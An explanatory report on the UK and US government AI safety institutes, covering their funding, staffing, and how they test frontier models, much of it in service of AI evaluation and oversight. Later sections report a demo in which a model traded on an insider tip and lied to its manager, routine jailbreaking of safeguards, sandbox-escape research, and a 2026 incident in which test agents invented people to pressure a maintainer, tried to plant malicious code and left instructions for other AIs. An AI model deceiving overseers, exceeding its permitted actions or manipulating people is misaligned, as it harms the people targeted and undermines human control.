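# Government AI safety institutes as a source of demand for evaluation science

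## What are the government AI institutes, and how can they create demand for research?

The government AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research how to test them. The UK and the US founded the first two within days of each other in November 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped both with a Japanese institute founded in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and their work centred on evaluations.

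### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the UK institute's founding paper, states that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions on a model's release.

In one of the earliest evaluations, which was very simple, researchers at AISI counted how many of 101 microbiology questions a set of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) answered correctly between 2021 and 2023. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in those two years. A policymaker can conclude that models were quickly getting better at answering technical questions in biology. The score does not show whether a person with bad intentions could do more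 harm with the model than with a search engine, and adding more questions would not settle that.

AISI regarded the question sets as broad but shallow, so it planned other kinds of test alongside them. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out a model's harmful abilities or break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with existing tools such as web search. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a multi-step task. For the government's 2023 summit, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, supplied an example of an agent evaluation in which an AI agent had to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

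The early studies had obvious gaps. When the security firm Trail of Bits assessed how much language models could help a novice carry out a cyber-attack, it relied on its experts' judgement and did not measure how novices did without a model. AISI called the field a nascent science with "virtually no established standards of best practice", so a government that wanted good tests in 2023 could not simply buy them ready-made.

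### Why governments wanted tests of their own

Sunak (2023), then the UK's prime minister, made the political case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered to the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that they had incentives to compete on speed, and that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

That was a little too strong. ARC Evals, as METR was then called, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had pointed out the month before. The founding paper is more careful. It acknowledges that a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, but bases its case on two problems that these few testers did not solve: most evaluation took place inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and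 the companies had no common standard of quality or consistency.

A further argument concerned national security. To find out whether a model helps someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which information matters, and states keep much of that secret. The department concluded that only governments could run such evaluations. This looks like the hardest argument to answer, because a private tester cannot make up for missing secret information with greater skill.

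Testing also suited a government that did not want to legislate yet. Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. On this view, the state had to learn what the models could do before regulating them.

### How the two institutes came about

The British institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government committed an initial £100 million in April 2023. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with the same freedom to make decisions quickly. By then, AI companies had committed to give it early or priority access to their models. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

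On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. A second agreement mattered more for the institutes. According to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. On the summit's last day, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. Its first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to have tests in place before companies launched the powerful models they expected to release in 2024.

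The US effort began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to launch an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating AI, with a focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Energy Department the same period to start building its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up US AISI under NIST to help carry out the order (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023, *At the Direction of President Biden*). NIST (2023) immediately invited outside organisations to join a consortium on new evaluation methods. Early in 2024, the Commerce Secretary appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham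 Tabassi as its chief technology officer (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

AISI inherited a research team and promises of access to models, while US AISI inherited an agency's expertise in measurement and standards, along with a presidential deadline for written guidance.

The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024 under which their institutes would work together. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) sets out the terms. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also explore staff exchanges and share information, within the limits of national law and contracts. The contractual limit matters because an institute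 learns much of what it knows about an unreleased model from the developer, on terms the developer has agreed to.

### What neither institute could compel

Neither institute had the power to make a developer hand over a model. The founding paper describes AISI as "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for release decisions, and acknowledges that its research and evaluations would depend on access to the companies' systems. The Bletchley agreement on testing was also voluntary. According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub Rishi Sunak says*, Sunak expected that binding requirements would probably have to follow but preferred to move quickly without them.

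The American position was slightly different. The executive order legally required companies developing the largest models (provisionally, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations) to report to the government on their training plans, their security, and the results of their red-team tests. It did not require them to let US AISI test the models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

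The UK still lacks statutory powers for model access, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed among ten failings in the country's framework in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, observed that AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. In October 2026 ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In the US, a newer executive order again relies on voluntary participation, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

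In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), speaking as the UK's AI minister, traced the idea of expert state inspection to the four factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, and the inspectors gave the state the means to enforce them. With AI, the UK hired the experts before it had a law for them to enforce.

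The institutes' dependence on companies for access probably affected what they wanted from research. Inspectors with a warrant get in even if their inspections are poor, but testers who need an invitation have to offer the company something, such as a weakness its own staff had missed or knowledge of weapons that it cannot lawfully hold. This gives them a reason to invest in better methods, and also to stay on good terms with the company. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some analysts already worried about how closeness to industry would affect the institutes' impartiality.

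### The channels of demand

In this report, demand for research exists when someone gives researchers a practical reason to take up a question they would otherwise have left alone, or to do more work on one they were already studying. The reason can be a salary, a contract, access to something they cannot get elsewhere, or a new requirement that somebody has to meet. A minister's statement that a subject is important does not create demand unless it leads to such a reason.

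An institute creates demand most directly by hiring. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind before he joined AISI as a research director in early 2024. An institute can also buy services, as the taskforce did in autumn 2023 through contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI (Vigilance Security Magazine, *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*). A third option is to give grants, for which the AI Security Institute cites a total of more than £15 million. Contractors work on the institute's question, while grant applicants usually propose their own and fit it to the funder's theme, so grants can draw out ideas that the institute's staff would not have had.

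Building tools reduces the work other researchers have to do. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use, as announced in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A university group that adopts Inspect doesn't have to write its own software, and may never have any contact with the institute.

Access to unreleased models creates demand for tests that are ready in advance and will work on an unfamiliar system in the time before its launch. AISI had begun testing such models by February 2024, and Hogarth reported that more than 20 partner organisations were helping to build the tests.

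Guidance creates demand when others are required to use it. Under the 2023 executive order, developers of the largest models had to report red-team results based on NIST's guidance, so companies would need people to carry out any method NIST wrote down. After the order was revoked, NIST had to convince companies that its guidance was worth following.

Published results give other researchers a number to check or beat. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Researchers want harder tasks when they see such progress, because a test that models nearly always pass can no longer be used to distinguish between them. But publication has created less demand than it could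 have. AISI explained in 2024 that it publishes only a selection of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. As a result, outsiders cannot reproduce the work it withholds.

### Creating, enlarging and redirecting

The same channel can have quite different effects on a field, and a count of papers or staff will not separate them.

An institute *creates* a line of research when nobody was pursuing it and nobody else was about to. The founding paper promised to concentrate on work that academia and industry could not or did not take forward. The most plausible example is tests built on secret knowledge of weapons, which outsiders lack. But a promise is weak evidence, and showing that an institute created a line of research requires looking for earlier work and finding none.

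An institute *enlarges* a line of research when the work already existed and the institute adds money, people or access. The taskforce's first partnerships mostly did this. ARC Evals was already testing whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources, and Trail of Bits was an established security firm. The institute's contribution in such cases depends on how much the work grew and whether other funders would have paid for the same growth.

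An institute *redirects* research when it draws people away from other work. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who in June 2023 was the UK department's only specialist in frontier AI, had paused a PhD to take the job. Irving was best known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than humans, and had worked on safety for years before AISI hired him. The field's gain from his move is the value of his work at AISI minus the value of what he would have done at Google DeepMind, which nobody can observe.

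Institute funding often both expands research and redirects existing effort. A contract with Trail of Bits expands research on AI and cyber-attacks, but it also redirects the firm's engineers if they would otherwise have been securing other clients' software. This redirection can be missing from the institutes' own measures of progress. Hogarth's main indicator for AISI was the team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. When a researcher with eight years of experience moves from a company to the institute, that figure rises by eight without any increase in the world's supply of experienced researchers.

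## How many people and how much money did the institutes add?

By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a reported budget of £66 million a year. CAISI had less than a third of AISI's staff and about $15 million in funding. Both are small for government bodies, but they joined a field that was also small.

### AISI's growth

The AI Security Institute reports that its team grew from Rajkumar alone in June 2023 to more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026.

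The two later figures may cover different groups of staff. "Technical staff" could include engineers who maintain software and computing systems, in which case the number of researchers grew by less than the totals suggest. The figures are also net of departures, so if ten researchers leave and AISI hires ten others, the total stays the same even though the institute has lost what the first ten knew about its tests.

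The amount of money is less certain. The first £100 million was a commitment to the taskforce, with no yearly rate. The £66 million is an annual figure. It roughly agrees with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Six times CAISI's $15 million is $90 million, or about £67 million at $1.35 to the pound. This is probably not independent confirmation, since Transformer may have used the same British figure.

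Dividing £66 million by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee, but that isn't the cost of employing one, because the budget also covers support staff, computing and grants to outside researchers. Comparisons over time may soon become harder because a different department will account for AISI's spending. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*.

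### Where AISI found its staff

Hogarth described AISI as a "startup inside the government". AISI hired senior people early and named them publicly. By May 2024 its research directors were Irving and two Oxford academics, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had joined in October 2023. Governments rarely match what AI companies pay, so the chance to work with well-known researchers was probably a large part of what AISI could offer recruits.

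It could also offer contact with the security services. The advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Leung now also advises the prime minister on AI.

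In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the US and partly to recruit there. An agreement with Canada also allowed the two countries' institutes to lend each other staff.

By May 2024 the early team had built AI agents that placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. Skill at building agents matters for evaluation because a tester who builds weak agents will underestimate what a model can do.

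Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments struggle to build and retain this kind of expertise at scale. They would prefer private auditors to do most of the work under public oversight. AISI shows that at least one government can build such a team. It is less clear whether AISI can retain its staff, because its headcounts leave out departures.

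### Recruitment in the US

CAISI has had more trouble with staffing, especially at senior levels. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

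The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, expects CAISI to have to pay senior researchers and team leads more than that. CAISI could do so through special pay authorities for senior scientists or appointments outside the normal competitive service. It can also borrow people from other agencies, though IFP regards this as a stopgap.

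Despite these limits, CAISI has some highly regarded researchers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

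Removing Burns probably did more damage than the loss of one director. Much of the world's experience with frontier models is in a handful of companies. Former staff of one of these companies have good reason not to apply if a political quarrel with it can end an appointment within a week.

### What Congress has provided

CAISI and its predecessor received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. (A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The 2026 figure was a maximum, since the statement accompanying the spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for expanding its AI work through CAISI.

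The usual figure of $15 million includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The fund lent $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. The loan was made before the centre was renamed CAISI, and its purpose is narrower than the centre's present mission. It is meant to pay for evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, and advice on how federal agencies can adopt AI securely.

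For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) breaks down the increase of just over $16 million into $11 million for evaluating US and foreign systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request would also fund 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. Yet the same budget would cut NIST as a whole by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added in 2026.

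As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for CAISI. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programmes, excluding local projects. That is about $119 million less than in 2026 on the same basis. A larger budget would make it easier for NIST to fund CAISI, but would not guarantee that it does so.

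In the meantime, the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's rate, which for CAISI would mean about $10 million a year. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. CAISI has about a third less money this fiscal year than last, unless NIST moves money from elsewhere or some of the loan remains unspent.

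A separate House bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate either amount.

### What would a fully equipped centre cost?

In 2026, IFP listed the tasks that the administration had given CAISI and estimated the staff and cost of each. Its totals were $26 million a year for a "limited" centre and $84 million a year for an "equipped" one.

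The limited centre could write baseline standards and run core tests on new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as help with weapons or cyber-attacks. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The administration's $27 million request matches this version almost exactly. The equipped centre could carry out every assigned task and would cost close to AISI's reported budget.

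IFP multiplies the $195,200 salary by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, based on NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries, and gets about $350,000 per employee. Dividing IFP's cost for each area of work by that figure gives a rough idea of how many staff it has in mind for the equipped centre.

| Area of work | Cost per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
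| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |

These areas come to $52 million and about 150 people. IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% of salary costs for overheads. On top of that, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. On the same assumptions, CAISI's $15 million would pay for a little over 30 people, and the limited centre would have nearly 60.

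Some of these assumptions raise the estimate and others lower it. IFP acknowledges that the flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It also assumes that other agencies will share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and that companies already measure general capabilities well enough for CAISI to spend little on them.

The weakest assumption is that tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates, which would let CAISI hire engineers at the start and later move them to other work. The rapid rise in models' scores on AISI's cyber tasks between 2023 and 2025 suggests that tests will need updating sooner. If they become outdated at a similar speed, CAISI will need to keep the 70 people developing them permanently. The computing budget of roughly $5 million to $6 million a year also looks tight because, as IFP points out, finding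 a model's highest ability takes repeated experiments with different set-ups.

On these two points, IFP's estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, even though IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI. The estimate is best read as the cost of a particular list of tasks at 2025 salaries. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched the UK's share of total government spending, but that figure has little to do with what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

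### The institutes' share of the field

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the whole field had a few hundred full-time evaluators. AISI's technical staff alone would equal about a third of that total if it is 300, or about a fifth if it is 500. Adding CAISI's staff, perhaps 30 people, would raise either share a little.

These shares are rough upper estimates, because some of AISI's technical staff build software or work on ways to make AI safer instead of testing models. But even if only half of the technical staff are evaluators, AISI employs a noticeable share of the world's evaluators, and it did not exist three years earlier.

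Counting published tests gives a different result. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, to the organisations that ran them. Developers had run 68% themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared across companies. This measure has its own bias because developers decide which tests to cite, and it counts a two-hour question set the same as a two-month study.

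Staff numbers are an even worse measure of research. DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models, and a larger team can test more of them. But whether those tests predict real harm depends on their design, and a larger team doesn't necessarily design better tests. One good method may also save other laboratories more work than ten additional employees could do.

Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and none credited to CAISI. AISI has almost six times the money, which may explain part of the gap, but CAISI may also have found weaknesses that nobody disclosed. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Its appropriation for the year stayed the same, but researchers elsewhere no longer had new CAISI results to check or build on.

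## What does a government test of a frontier model involve, and what have the tests found?

To test a frontier model, AISI obtains it from the developer, often before release, and runs prepared tasks on it for a few days to several weeks. It then reports to the developer and decides what to publish. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (AISI, October 2024) describes the procedure in the most detail. The basic steps have probably changed little since then, but the tasks have become far harder, and an incident in July 2026 forced AISI to change how it contains the models it tests.

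### Getting access

In August 2024 US AISI signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and US AISI planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with AISI. The testing agreements that CAISI made in 2026 were also voluntary. When CAISI announced them, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

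The AI Safety Institute (AISI) can't test every model. In February 2024 it said it chose models by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities, based partly on how much computing power developers had used to train them and how accessible they would be. Training compute is a convenient guide because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but relying on it can miss a smaller model with a dangerous speciality. AISI acknowledged that its approach could overlook risky systems.

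The kind of access testers get matters as much as the date. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and when a model refuses a question, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, which lacks this training, to test what the model can do, and for the version the public will use, to test how well the safeguards work. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the company's own evaluators about their findings.

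AISI asks the company to guarantee that it will not log AISI's tests, since a developer that recorded the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident. In return, AISI restricts information about an unreleased model to named groups of staff who need it, and uses separate code names for the company and the test.

### Choosing the risks and designing the tasks

AISI began with four areas: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Within misuse, it focused on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, where the harm could be very large. It later extended its work on societal impacts to criminal misuse.

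In an early test of societal impacts, the AI Safety Institute invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat only 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

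To test autonomous systems, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. A simulated colleague then offered it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. AISI presented this as a demonstration and said it did not show how often models would behave this way in real use.

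Ideally, testers base each task on a risk model, an account of the steps by which an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. If the worry is that a novice could get help with an attack, for example, AISI's testers should write prompts like a novice's. AISI suggests taking them directly from recordings of inexperienced people using a model. An expert's prompts would test for a different risk, because the expert already knows what to ask.

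Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless task that needs similar skills. This substitution is probably the weakest part of the procedure. A model can do well on the harmless task but fail at a step of the harmful one that the testers left out, or do badly on the harmless task and still help with the harmful one. AISI recognises that it has to validate such substitutes with experts. In October 2024 it was still working towards capability thresholds, which would specify in advance which results should trigger action by a developer or government.

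AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges to test cyber skills and AI agents. The tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find it. The model can take any route, and a program can check the answer instantly.

Red-teaming by experts is slower and harder to score. AISI has had experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as committing a specific crime, or start with a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. Experts usually try each scenario only once, so a surprising result may be partly luck.

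### Preparing before the model arrives

A developer may want to launch a model soon after giving AISI access to it, so AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments beforehand. It also drafts the report, including the general form of the claims it expects to make. AISI compares this with preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. However, testers can only tune the final prompts and settings once they have the model.

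The 2024 procedure had three tiers, and concerning results at one tier led to the next.

| Tier | Main work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tuning for the particular model, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

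A model that raised concerns at every tier would need well over a month of testing if the tiers ran one after another. Outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Even the longer period would barely cover the first two tiers, so the most thorough tests are the hardest to finish before release. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the two were similar enough.

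The tiers also depend on automated tests catching the first signs of a dangerous ability. If the tests miss them, nobody orders the expert study that might have found the ability. AISI described whether automated tests can catch these signs as an open scientific question, and called the three tiers an ideal it had not yet reached.

### Running and scoring the test

Once testers have the model, they begin elicitation, which means getting it to show its full ability. They try different prompts and settings, train it further on related tasks, and look for ways around its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools and work in repeated steps. In its first published cyber tests, AISI (2024) gave models a command line, a file editor and a way to run Python code. For harder challenges, it added the specialised software that human competitors use.

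Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their set-up on the tasks they use for the final score, because the set-up may then work only on those tasks. AISI therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate. It said in 2024 that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to be finding the most that a determined user could get from a model.

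AISI runs its tests with Inspect. Scoring is easy when there is a flag to find or a multiple-choice answer to check. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking scheme and a second language model applies it. AISI compares the second model's marks with those of human experts and adjusts the model to bring its marks closer to theirs.

AISI compares a model's score with the scores of other leading models, or of people whose level of skill is relevant to the risk being tested. A score of 60% means little without knowing whether novices score 10% or 70% on the same task, and whether those novices had internet access and a reason to try hard.

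AISI also tries to give credit for partial success, so that a test can show how close a model is to completing a task. For example, it divided the attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated network for testing attack and defence (a "cyber range"), into 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Testers ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed, so they could see models improving before any of them completed all 32.

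### What the developer and the public learn

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) aims to report to the developer before release, so that the company can still act on the findings. If the testers have broken a safeguard, the developer can strengthen it against that attack. AISI has to give the company enough detail to trust a finding and fix the problem, without revealing its full method. It offers no warranty that its feedback is accurate.

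The public learns much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, although by then AISI had examined 22 models, which it did not name. AISI has since published more about individual models, especially on cyber-attacks, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the published results are typical.

### What the tests found in 2024

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, covering cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. The cyber tests used challenges from two public competitions. The most capable models solved more than half of those from picoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students. AISI also used harder challenges from CSAW, a university-run competition. Some models' training data may have included solutions to challenges from either competition, which would inflate their scores.

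In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest results were in biology. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had access to software for analysing genetic data. Raconteur reported that the model also did far better than the comparison models in engineering and reasoning.

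The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the model's ability could help people engineer harmful organisms. The finding makes this more plausible but falls well short of showing it, because interpreting a sequence is only one part of laboratory biology, and making a pathogen also takes materials and practical skill. An uplift study would be better evidence on whether the model could help.

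In the same test, testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals. AISI noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, so the result doesn't suggest that Anthropic's safeguards were unusually poor. The weak safeguards still made the biology result more important, because they left the model's biology abilities open to more people.

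The second joint test, published in December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1 and had less striking results. According to Raconteur, o1 was roughly level with an earlier OpenAI model in biology and did worse in general reasoning and coding. (Raconteur calls the earlier model "GPT-o4", almost certainly a slip for GPT-4o.) The institutes also saw reliability and tool-use problems specific to o1. A model that handles the testers' tools badly will score badly whatever its underlying ability, so these results may reflect the testers' set-up as much as o1 itself. The model might have done better if the testers had had more time to adapt the scaffolding.

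### From trends to the hardest cyber range

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. It compared several generations of language models, released between 2022 and October 2025. Comparing generations is more useful for policy than a single test because it shows how quickly an ability is changing. Some errors also matter less, because a set of tasks that is slightly too easy is too easy for every model, and the direction of the trend should still be right.

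Safeguards had improved too. AISI measured how long its red-teamers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safeguards. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described "huge strides" in protection but acknowledged that AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Raconteur reports that such testing involved 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of the 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed at least once, so even this low success rate leaves them vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying.

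These findings went out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and AISI started building harder ranges. The hardest, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a way in that nobody had planted. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness, so there was always something for a model to find if it kept searching.

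*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. Two of the three OpenAI models that AISI tested solved the range in every run they completed.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
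|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time in its ranges, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Success on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the two strongest models, but time and cost still do. Both fell by more than 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The range's short life is a further reason to doubt IFP's assumption that tests last for years.

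The result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network. A typical run took 15 hours, and a real company might notice an intruder in that time. The models' cyber safeguards were also off, so the result does not describe the versions that the public can use, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states.

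Despite these limits, the newer models' success where GPT-5.6 Sol failed reflects a real increase in ability, unless the setup error helped only the newer models. AISI had switched off the safeguards of all three models, so safeguards don't explain the difference.

### How containment became part of the method

A model that can break into a well-defended network could also do damage outside the test. AISI had written guidance on this before its incident. AISI says its protocol for sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code, lets testers limit a model's tools, stop it from breaking out into its host computer, and control its contact with other systems, including the internet.

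Much of the research that followed dealt with the sandbox. In March 2026 AISI released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A month later it reported that an agent inside a sandbox had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. But AISI left internet access open for its cyber tests, because real attackers download tools and models without that access might look less capable than they are.

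In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a real maintainer, who refused the code. It also messaged other people to try to get them to run harmful code, and left instructions where other AI systems might find them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

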